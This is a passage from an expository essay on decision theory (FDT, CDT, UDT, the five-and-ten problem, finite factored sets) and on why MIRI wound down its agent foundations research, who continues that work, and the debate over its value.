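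Defenders of CDT answer that the problem rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to what people do, not how they think, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. They also object to holding the prediction fixed while the choice changes. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. The comparison is strongest for a perfect predictor. A predictor who errs 1% of the time could be wrong about this choice, so a CDT agent who imagines such an error is imagining something possible.

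Yudkowsky and Soares also argue against CDT with the Death in Damascus problem, which gives Levinstein and Soares's "Cheating Death in Damascus" its title. Death, who perfectly predicts where people will be, tells a man in Damascus that he will come for him tomorrow. The man can stay, or flee to Aleppo at a cost of \$1,000. If he follows CDT and expects to stay, he wants to flee, and once he expects to flee, he wants to stay. Someone then offers him, for \$1, a truly random coin that would give him a 50% chance of escaping. He turns it down because he treats Death's location as independent of his choice, and so thinks he already has at least a 50% chance without the coin. An FDT agent buys the coin or, if none is offered, stays in Damascus and saves the \$1,000.

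### XOR blackmail

EDT and FDT agents part ways when a correlation involves no dependence. In XOR blackmail, a homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her \$1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter asking for \$1,000 only if exactly one of two things holds: the house is free of termites and she will pay on receiving the letter, or it has termites and she will not pay. (XOR, or "exclusive or", is the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true.)

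The letter has now arrived. An EDT agent reasons that if she pays, she can be sure she has no termites, and if she refuses, she can be sure she has them. She prefers the first piece of news and pays. But paying does nothing to termites, as becomes clear from comparing the two kinds of homeowner:

| | House has termites | House has none |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay | No letter, loses \$1,000,000 | Letter, loses \$1,000 |
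| Would refuse | Letter, loses \$1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

Refusing is never worse, and it saves \$1,000 whenever the house is sound. CDT and FDT agents both refuse, but they disagree about what would have happened otherwise. The CDT agent thinks that if she had paid, she would still have received the letter and had termites, which would mean that the perfect predictor had made a mistake. The FDT agent thinks that if she were someone who pays, the letter would not have come.

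### Choosing before seeing

FDT differs from CDT and EDT when the agent's response to an observation affects whether it makes that observation. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds a man dying in the desert and will take him to the city only if he will pay her \$1,000 once they arrive. She can detect lies with 99% accuracy. An agent who follows CDT or EDT knows he will have nothing to gain by paying once he is in the city, so he can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves him behind. An FDT agent would pay on arrival, so he can promise honestly, and the driver saves his life.

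The FDT agent would also leave the \$1,000 behind in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. It uses what it sees to identify which output of its function it is choosing, not to rule out possibilities.

This is the idea behind UDT, the updateless theory in the tiling theorems. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it with a card game. Alice draws a card, equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability $p$ that it is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. When the card is low, showing it costs her nothing. But if she shows low cards, Bob will know that any hidden card is high, and she will lose \$1 whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents per game on average. If she never shows her card, Bob can only say one half, and she loses 25 cents every game. An updateless Alice hides the low card even though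 showing it would be better for her at that moment.

An agent with such a policy can still give in to blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer demands \$1,000, threatens \$1,000,000 of damage, and acts only if she predicts that her victim will pay. Paying costs \$1,000, while refusing costs, on average, \$1,000,000 multiplied by the chance that she wrongly predicts payment. An FDT agent refuses if that chance is below 0.1% and pays if it is above.

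### The objections

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher Will MacAskill described a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death. Right is empty but costs \$100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted the agent would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion times, and she left a note saying she had predicted Right. The agent is alone in the universe and will never face a predictor again. An FDT agent takes Left and burns to death. MacAskill thinks any decision theory should meet a condition he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent that is certain what each action will bring should take the best one.

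Demski replied in a comment on MacAskill's essay that one should judge a policy by its expected value before the agent has seen anything. By that standard, an agent who would take Right pays \$100 almost every time, while one who would take Left burns once in a trillion trillion cases. Left is the better policy unless the agent would pay more than about $10^{26}$ dollars to avoid burning. Another commenter pointed out that MacAskill doesn't specify whether the simulated agent sees a bomb. If it sees an empty box, then an agent facing a real bomb knows the predictor has erred, and even a UDT agent takes Right. So the objection works only if the simulated agent sees a bomb too.

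Demski's reply defends the policy well, but MacAskill's complaint is about the act. No neutral premise decides whether a theory of rational choice should evaluate policies or acts. MacAskill would use CDT to judge each separately, so it can be right to become the sort of person who cooperates even when defecting is right.

The Bomb case weakens the argument that FDT must be correct because its followers get more of what they want, since someone already facing the bomb does better by following CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand, but they concede that they can't yet define fairness precisely.

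Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* adds a case in which following FDT seems to make a person's whole life worse. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant having no children, he would probably not exist, so as an FDT agent he has children and is miserable.

Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, also has a more technical objection. A function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so an FDT agent that considers an action it will not take must suppose a mathematical falsehood, and nobody has defined how to do that. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they accept everything that follows, including contradictions. By that rule, if FDT's output were different, box B would be empty and would also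 contain a million dollars. The agent's revised beliefs would also violate the laws of probability, because the agent would still be certain of axioms that refute its supposition. It is also unclear whether FDT's answers in other problems would stay the same if its answer in one problem were different.

Yudkowsky and Soares had already said that FDT's main drawback was the lack of such an account. Their formula requires a graph of what depends on the function's output, which they assume is given. Pearl explained how to infer a causal graph from data, but no one has done the same for logical dependence. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), a defence of FDT on the forum LessWrong, derives one-boxing from the assumption that agent and predictor depend on the same function. The derivation is sound, but it assumes the dependence that Schwarz wanted someone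 to define.

Kocurek gives the fullest reply in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. He prefers CDT, but argues that the difficulty arises only for an agent that is certain which function it computes. Most people aren't certain, so they can suppose that "my way of deciding, whatever it is, leads me to take one box", which is possible. For agents that do know their function, he points to several existing theories of reasoning about impossibilities, though which one to use remains open. He also argues that the revised beliefs can obey the laws of probability if one separates the agent's logical vocabulary from the theorist's.

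Kocurek largely answers Schwarz's objection for human decisions, but it still applies to programs that can read their own source code, which MIRI designed its decision theory for. MacAskill's related worry also remains. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one would omit it, and omits the sign wherever an ordinary one would show it. Whether the two run the same algorithm depends on what the sign means to its users. Without a rule for such cases, an FDT agent can't tell which predictors share its function.

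### The five-and-ten problem

Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, tried two ways of defining counterfactuals for such a program, one using graphs and one using proofs. The five-and-ten choice, in which a proof-searching agent takes the smaller bill, shows exactly how the use of proofs can fail. Call the agent $A$, and let the universe $U$ be a program that outputs whatever $A$ outputs. $A$ knows the code of both and searches for proofs of sentences of the form

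$$(A = 5 \to U = x)\ \wedge\ (A = 10 \to U = y),$$

where $x$ and $y$ can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with $x > y$, it outputs 5. Otherwise it outputs 10. Let $P$ be the sentence with $x = 5$ and $y = 0$, so that taking the ten yields nothing.

1. Suppose $P$ has a proof. Given a long enough search, $A$ finds a proof with $x > y$ and outputs 5.
2. $U$ then outputs 5, so the first half of $P$ is true. The second half is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
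3. Steps 1 and 2 use only the code of the two programs, so the formal system can carry them out. It proves "if $P$ is provable, then $P$".
4. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves $P$, and $A$ finds the proof and takes the five.

Every step is valid, and $P$ is true. The program is a working example of Schwarz's first worry, because once the system can prove that $A$ outputs 5, any statement follows from "$A$ outputs 10".

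The obvious fixes help only in part. An agent that acts on the shortest proof it finds will take the ten here, because the intended proof is very short. But rewriting $U$ to do the same thing in a way that is harder to predict lengthens the intended proof much more than the misleading one. Making the agent uncertain about its hardware doesn't solve the problem either. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an EDT agent that nearly always takes \$1 when it could take \$100. It takes the \$100 only when a cosmic ray strikes its circuits, and then it needs a \$1,000 check-up. So it expects to lose money by taking the \$100, and keeps taking the \$1.

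The right answer looks easy to whoever poses the problem, because they have already separated the agent from the rest of the world and can swap in a different agent. The agent cannot view its own situation this way.

### Finite factored sets

If someone must supply FDT's graph, it would help to know where graphs come from. Pearl's method infers causal order from statistics, but someone must first choose the variables. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021), Garrabrant wanted to start with only a finite set $S$ of possible outcomes and their probabilities. Pearl's basic method can't handle all the variables definable on $S$, because many of them fully determine one another.

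Garrabrant treats a variable as a partition of $S$, which divides the outcomes into groups that share a value. His main definitions are these:

- A factorization of $S$ is a set of variables, each with at least two values, such that choosing a value for each one picks out exactly one outcome. The variables in it are its factors.
- The history of a variable $X$, written $h(X)$, is the smallest set of factors whose values determine the value of $X$.
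- $X$ and $Y$ are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common.
- $X$ is before $Y$ if $h(X) \subseteq h(Y)$, and strictly before $Y$ if $h(Y)$ also contains some further factor.

Take two bits, $X$ and $Y$, and let $Z = X \text{ XOR } Y$, which is 1 when the bits differ. Suppose the probabilities are as follows:

| $X$ | $Y$ | $Z$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 18% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2% |
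| 1 | 0 | 1 | 8% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 72% |

$X$ is 1 with probability 80% and $Z$ is 1 with probability 10%. Both are 1 with probability 8%, which is the product, and the probabilities of the other combinations are also products, so $X$ and $Z$ are independent. $X$ and $Y$ are dependent, because both are 1 with probability 72%, where independence would give about 59%. $Y$ and $Z$ are also dependent.

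A set of four outcomes has four factorizations. Three are the pairs $\{X, Y\}$, $\{X, Z\}$ and $\{Y, Z\}$, and the fourth has a single factor that specifies the outcome. Garrabrant requires the factors to be independent, which rules out $\{X, Y\}$ and $\{Y, Z\}$ because the variables in each pair are correlated in the data. The single factor fits any data, but it would make the independence of $X$ and $Z$ a numerical coincidence. That leaves $\{X, Z\}$. In this factorization, $h(X) = \{X\}$ and $h(Y) = \{X, Z\}$, because $Y$ depends on both factors, so $X$ is strictly before $Y$. A causal graph containing only $X$ and $Y$ could have its arrow in either direction.

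The conclusion also holds if the four outcomes are a coarse view of a larger factored set, as long as $X$ and $Z$ are orthogonal. $Y$ and $Z$ together determine $X$, so every factor in $h(X)$ lies in $h(Y)$ or $h(Z)$. Because $X$ and $Z$ are orthogonal, none lies in $h(Z)$, so $h(Y)$ contains all of $h(X)$. By the same argument, $h(Y)$ also contains all of $h(Z)$, so it is larger than $h(X)$.

Garrabrant's central theorem justifies moving between probabilities and structure. It states that two variables are orthogonal, given a third, exactly when they are independent given that third variable in every probability distribution on the factored set. The theorem covers only finite sets, and the search for a factorization quickly becomes large. A set of 8 outcomes has 1,681 factorizations, and a set of 24 has more than $10^{21}$. The method also yields only an order among variables, and an agent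 needs more than that to know what would happen if it acted differently.

Garrabrant's earlier Cartesian frames, from 2020, deal with the boundary between agent and environment. A frame is a table whose rows are the agent's options, whose columns are the environment's options, and whose entries are the resulting worlds. Different frames can therefore describe the same worlds but place the boundary differently.

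### Learning from kept promises

Another approach is to let the agent learn from experience which choices bring high rewards. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) defines a rational agent without assuming that it knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Each hypothesis pairs recommended actions with a predicted reward for taking them. Roughly, the agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that deliver the high rewards they predict.

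Suppose such an agent faces the five-and-ten choice repeatedly. One hypothesis recommends taking the ten and predicts a reward of \$10. Each test confirms this prediction, so the agent learns to take the ten without having to prove anything about its own code. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem about the strategies that several such agents can settle on when they face one another. In game theory, folk theorems describe the range of outcomes players can sustain over many rounds.

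Like a logical inductor, this agent has guarantees only in the long run, and it needs decisions that recur. Tests can also mislead it, as random exploration misled the would-be security guard, because other people may respond differently to an isolated test than to a habit.

Updateless choice, by contrast, handles predictors well but requires the agent's earlier self to have foreseen every situation. An agent smaller than its world will keep encountering possibilities it never considered. The 2025 tiling theorems for UDT don't remove this limit, because the agent they describe still judges every choice by its original beliefs.

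## Why MIRI ended the work, who continues it, and whether it is worth doing

MIRI stopped funding research on these questions at the end of June 2024, when most of them were still open. That date is easy to confuse with 2020, when MIRI gave up on a different research programme, or 2023, when it changed its overall strategy.

### How MIRI wound the work down

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push of 2017, which consisted of mostly secret, programming-heavy projects and not agent foundations, had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI began cutting back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, according to its funding update (MIRI 2024). Over the next two years its leaders looked for a better plan, and MIRI kept supporting Garrabrant and Demski's team on a smaller scale.

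In 2023 MIRI turned to policy and communications. Some of its staff found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, more impressive than they had expected, and became more pessimistic about how much time was left. In a poll that autumn, the median MIRI researcher expected AI of roughly human generality in nine years. The public and politicians took warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had thought they would.

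Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, set out the institute's strategy in January 2024. Its main aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Research was likely to have a lower priority, though he still planned to continue it. One colleague dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was what MIRI did best and that its experience in agent foundations could help produce theory for regulators.

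The agent foundations team lasted another six months. In its newsletter that June, MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the others would leave at the end of the month and work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but as AI advanced, they had come to doubt that this type of work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus. They also considered making it an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella, with its own restricted funding, an arrangement MIRI compared to that of the research group AI Impacts. They chose a complete separation instead.

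Lack of money does not explain the decision. MIRI expected to end 2024 with \$16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. Its projected spending for 2024 was \$5.6 million, within the range of the previous five years.

Demski gave his own account that August in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). He wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team, and that the discussions beforehand had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He had been out of a job for a little over a month, had not yet found funding, and had opened a Patreon page where readers could pay for his work.

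He also had doubts about how MIRI had worked. Secret research had left him somewhat burned out, and he thought it went significantly slower because outsiders couldn't respond to it. People at MIRI had always had the idea that a good enough result would make something happen, but it was unclear, at least to him, what.

The decision puzzled some readers of the newsletter, because MIRI was now campaigning for a halt to AI development, which would give slow theoretical research the time it needed. One commenter asked why MIRI would not at least sponsor work that could make use of the extra time. Someone at MIRI replied that it still sponsored some alignment research and was open to projects that would be useful only after a pause. This person said MIRI's leaders were not hopeful enough about agent foundations in particular, though the person also thought it was good that the research existed.

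Soares and Yudkowsky also doubted the work because they believed that humanity should find ways to make people smarter before attempting technical alignment. On that view, even a long pause in AI development would be better spent on increasing human intelligence than on alignment research.

Another commenter had drafted an open letter against the separation but dropped it after talking to the team. The commenter came to think that the researchers would be better off raising their own money and setting their own agendas than staying in an organisation that had lost hope in their work. At that point the researchers had not agreed on a leader or a common agenda, and the most likely short-term arrangement was an umbrella organisation for individuals.

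### Who continues it

Arb Research has reviewed technical AI safety every year since 2023, listing active lines of research with some of the people involved, their funders and rough staffing. The first review could give the impression that work on agent foundations had already ended. Its theory section had no entry for Garrabrant and Demski's team, and its "Graveyard" appendix listed logical inductors, along with quantilizers, a MIRI proposal for agents that choose at random among their better options instead of always taking the best.

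In fact MIRI still employed the team, and logical inductors later played a part in new tiling results. The review had a loose inclusion rule. Its compiler only had to have heard of a line of research and know that at least one person had recently worked on it. The review drew on public documents and private correspondence, and according to its notes on method, it probably contained more than ten errors. It left out secret work and governance, so it could not show where most of MIRI's effort was going. It did list MIRI as a funder of Vanessa Kosoy, who is developing a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AI.

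The 2024 edition had an entry for a group led by Alex Altair, now called Dovetail, which averaged about two full-time people that year. The group was new, so it mostly produced exposition. The third edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, has separate entries for agent foundations and tiling.

| Line of research | 2023 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | No entry | Eight people named, including Demski, Altair and Eisenstat |
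| Tiling | No entry | Demski named; 1–10 full-time |
| Kosoy's theory of agents | 2 full-time; funders include MIRI | 3 full-time; funders include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the UK's AI Security Institute |
| John Wentworth's natural abstractions | About 2 full-time | 1–10 full-time |

Wentworth studies whether different minds tend to learn the same concepts. If they do, it may be possible to find the part of an AI that represents its goal and replace it with what its users want. Eisenstat also appears under this heading.

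By comparison, Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on the mainstream approach, which is to train models repeatedly towards better behaviour.

Demski is the clearest example of someone continuing MIRI's programme. When he left, people inside and outside MIRI advised him to keep doing roughly what he had been doing. He continued working on tiling and published two papers on it in 2025. He hopes the results will show when an AI would preserve its own safety-relevant properties, and when people would be justified in trusting an AI. In 2026 he was still working on both the theorems and their motivation. The 2025 review doesn't name Garrabrant under any of the four headings, but its lists of names are partial.

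Much of the other new work comes from people who were not on MIRI's team. Cole Wyeth, who wrote with Hutter on how AIXI fails as an embedded agent, contributed to at least four of the ten outputs that the review lists for agent foundations in 2025. Altair has run a fellowship to bring in new researchers. Individuals and very small groups, each with its own agenda, now do the kind of work that MIRI once ran as a single team.

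### The argument over its value

The case for the research rests on four premises:

1. Powerful AI systems will pursue goals.
2. Present concepts of agency are too confused to make such systems safe.
3. A theory of idealised agents will apply to the systems that people actually build.
4. The theory can arrive in time to be useful.

Few people in the debate dispute the first premise. Companies already sell AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and some researchers report that larger language models have more coherent preferences. The main alternative to building agents is "Scientist AI", a proposal from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues for powerful systems that model the world without pursuing goals in it. If developers built only such systems, a theory of agents would matter much less. But one proposed use of Scientist AI is to help people build superintelligent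 agents more safely, so it may only postpone the need for such a theory.

The second premise is that the concepts are confused and that the confusion will matter. The evidence for the first claim is strong, because nobody has a satisfactory account of what would have happened if a known program had produced a different output. On the second claim, *Agent Foundations*, a topic page on the forum LessWrong, notes that some people think alignment depends on clearing up the confusion, while others prefer more practical methods. Demski is in the first group and regards confusion about concepts such as human values as the main obstacle to progress in AI safety.

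Someone in the second camp can grant that the concepts are confused and still point out that engineers built working steam engines long before anyone understood thermodynamics. Applying this reasoning to AI relies on assumptions that Arb Research spells out: progress is fairly smooth, models learn roughly human concepts, and making a system capable is harder than making it safe. If these hold, developers can find and correct mistakes as they go. The case for agent foundations is strongest if the assumptions fail, especially if nobody can correct the first serious mistake.

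Critics have focused on the third premise. In 2025 Altair published the essay *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, and one reader responded by comparing the field to string theory. The reader argued that string theorists study energies no experiment can reach, while agent foundations researchers study ideal superintelligences nobody can test. In this comparison, both fields use familiar things, such as known particles or existing AI systems, mainly as targets to fit their models to.

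Altair called this a misconception, saying that the goal was to understand agency in general and that the resulting theory should make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. The critic replied that, whatever the goal, the method was still to study ideal superintelligence, and asked to see the predictions. The critic doubted that the field's models were relevant because the field had persistently failed to produce such predictions.

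Altair was describing an aim, and the critic is right about the record. Logical induction, the tiling theorems and finite factored sets are mathematical results about idealised objects, and none of them has produced a confirmed prediction about a real AI system.

A theory can also be useful in ways other than prediction. The 2025 review describes a plan in which researchers first look for impossibility results and for conditions that any aligned system must meet. Such results can save engineers from attempting something that cannot work, but they apply only to systems that satisfy their assumptions. The Löbian obstacle, for instance, stops an agent that acts only on formal proofs from trusting its successor. Today's language models don't choose their actions that way, so the theorem has little direct application to them. It is more useful as a warning that self-trust can fail in ways that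 are hard to see without working through the logic.

People have begun to apply the ideas to language models. *embedded agency as a lens on llm systems* uses them to examine worries that these systems can't guarantee correct work and may be misaligned. The essay supports research on guardrails but expresses doubt that anyone can give strong assurances about a system that was not designed for formal verification. This is a problem for the hope of building a safe agent from the ground up, because developers are instead training very large networks and then trying to understand them.

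Soares and Yudkowsky gave up the fourth premise. Open Philanthropy had already doubted the pace of the work in 2016, when it gave MIRI \$500,000 despite strong reservations about its research. It had asked outside experts to review several papers, and concluded that the papers together were about what one might expect from a bright but unsupervised graduate student in one to three years. The next year it gave \$3.75 million over three years, partly because an outside expert had been very impressed by logical induction. The same funder saw slow progress and a major result within about a year, which shows how hard it is to forecast this kind of research from its recent output.

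Even so, Soares and Yudkowsky had good reason to be pessimistic. Between 2016 and 2024 the team published nothing else that matched logical induction in scope, and AI improved much faster than the theory. If human researchers had to finish the work alone, the fourth premise would now be very hard to defend.

### Whether AI could finish it

Researchers may not have to finish the work themselves. The commenter who drafted the open letter in 2024 wanted agent foundations to be ready for a period in which AI could assist with research. Vladimir Nesov, a longtime LessWrong contributor, argued similarly in 2025 that even a very incomplete agenda gives people something to hand to capable AI systems when they arrive. Without one, he argued, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. By this argument, the research can be worth doing even for someone who expects such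 systems soon.

AI has since become good enough at mathematics to make the idea realistic. In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, and AI has gone on to settle open research problems. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), which is close to agent foundations and models conflicts between a person's present and future selves, acknowledges "substantial AI assistance" with its mathematics.

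Some open questions in agent foundations seem well suited to such help. Levine's question about how long proofs can be in the bounded version of Löb's theorem is precise, and a computer could check an answer. Whether a particular kind of updateless agent tiles is also a precise question, once someone has fully specified the agent and its beliefs.

For many of the others, a definition is missing. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from a definition of "counterfactual", but not that the definition captures what an agent should consider when it makes a choice.

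Choosing what to study is a different skill from proving theorems. An AI system can practise on proofs because a program can check every attempt, but it may take years to find out whether a research question was worth asking. AI's progress in mathematics is therefore only weak evidence that it could choose good questions.

This difference supports one half of Nesov's argument and weakens the other. If AI systems are poor judges of what to study, people have more reason to write down good questions in advance. But an agenda with its central definitions missing requires that kind of judgement, so giving it to them unfinished may produce many correct theorems about the wrong things. The few people still in the field can therefore probably contribute most by turning vague problems into exact ones. That takes far fewer people than completing the theory, and it is what MIRI's team did best, above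 all with logical induction.
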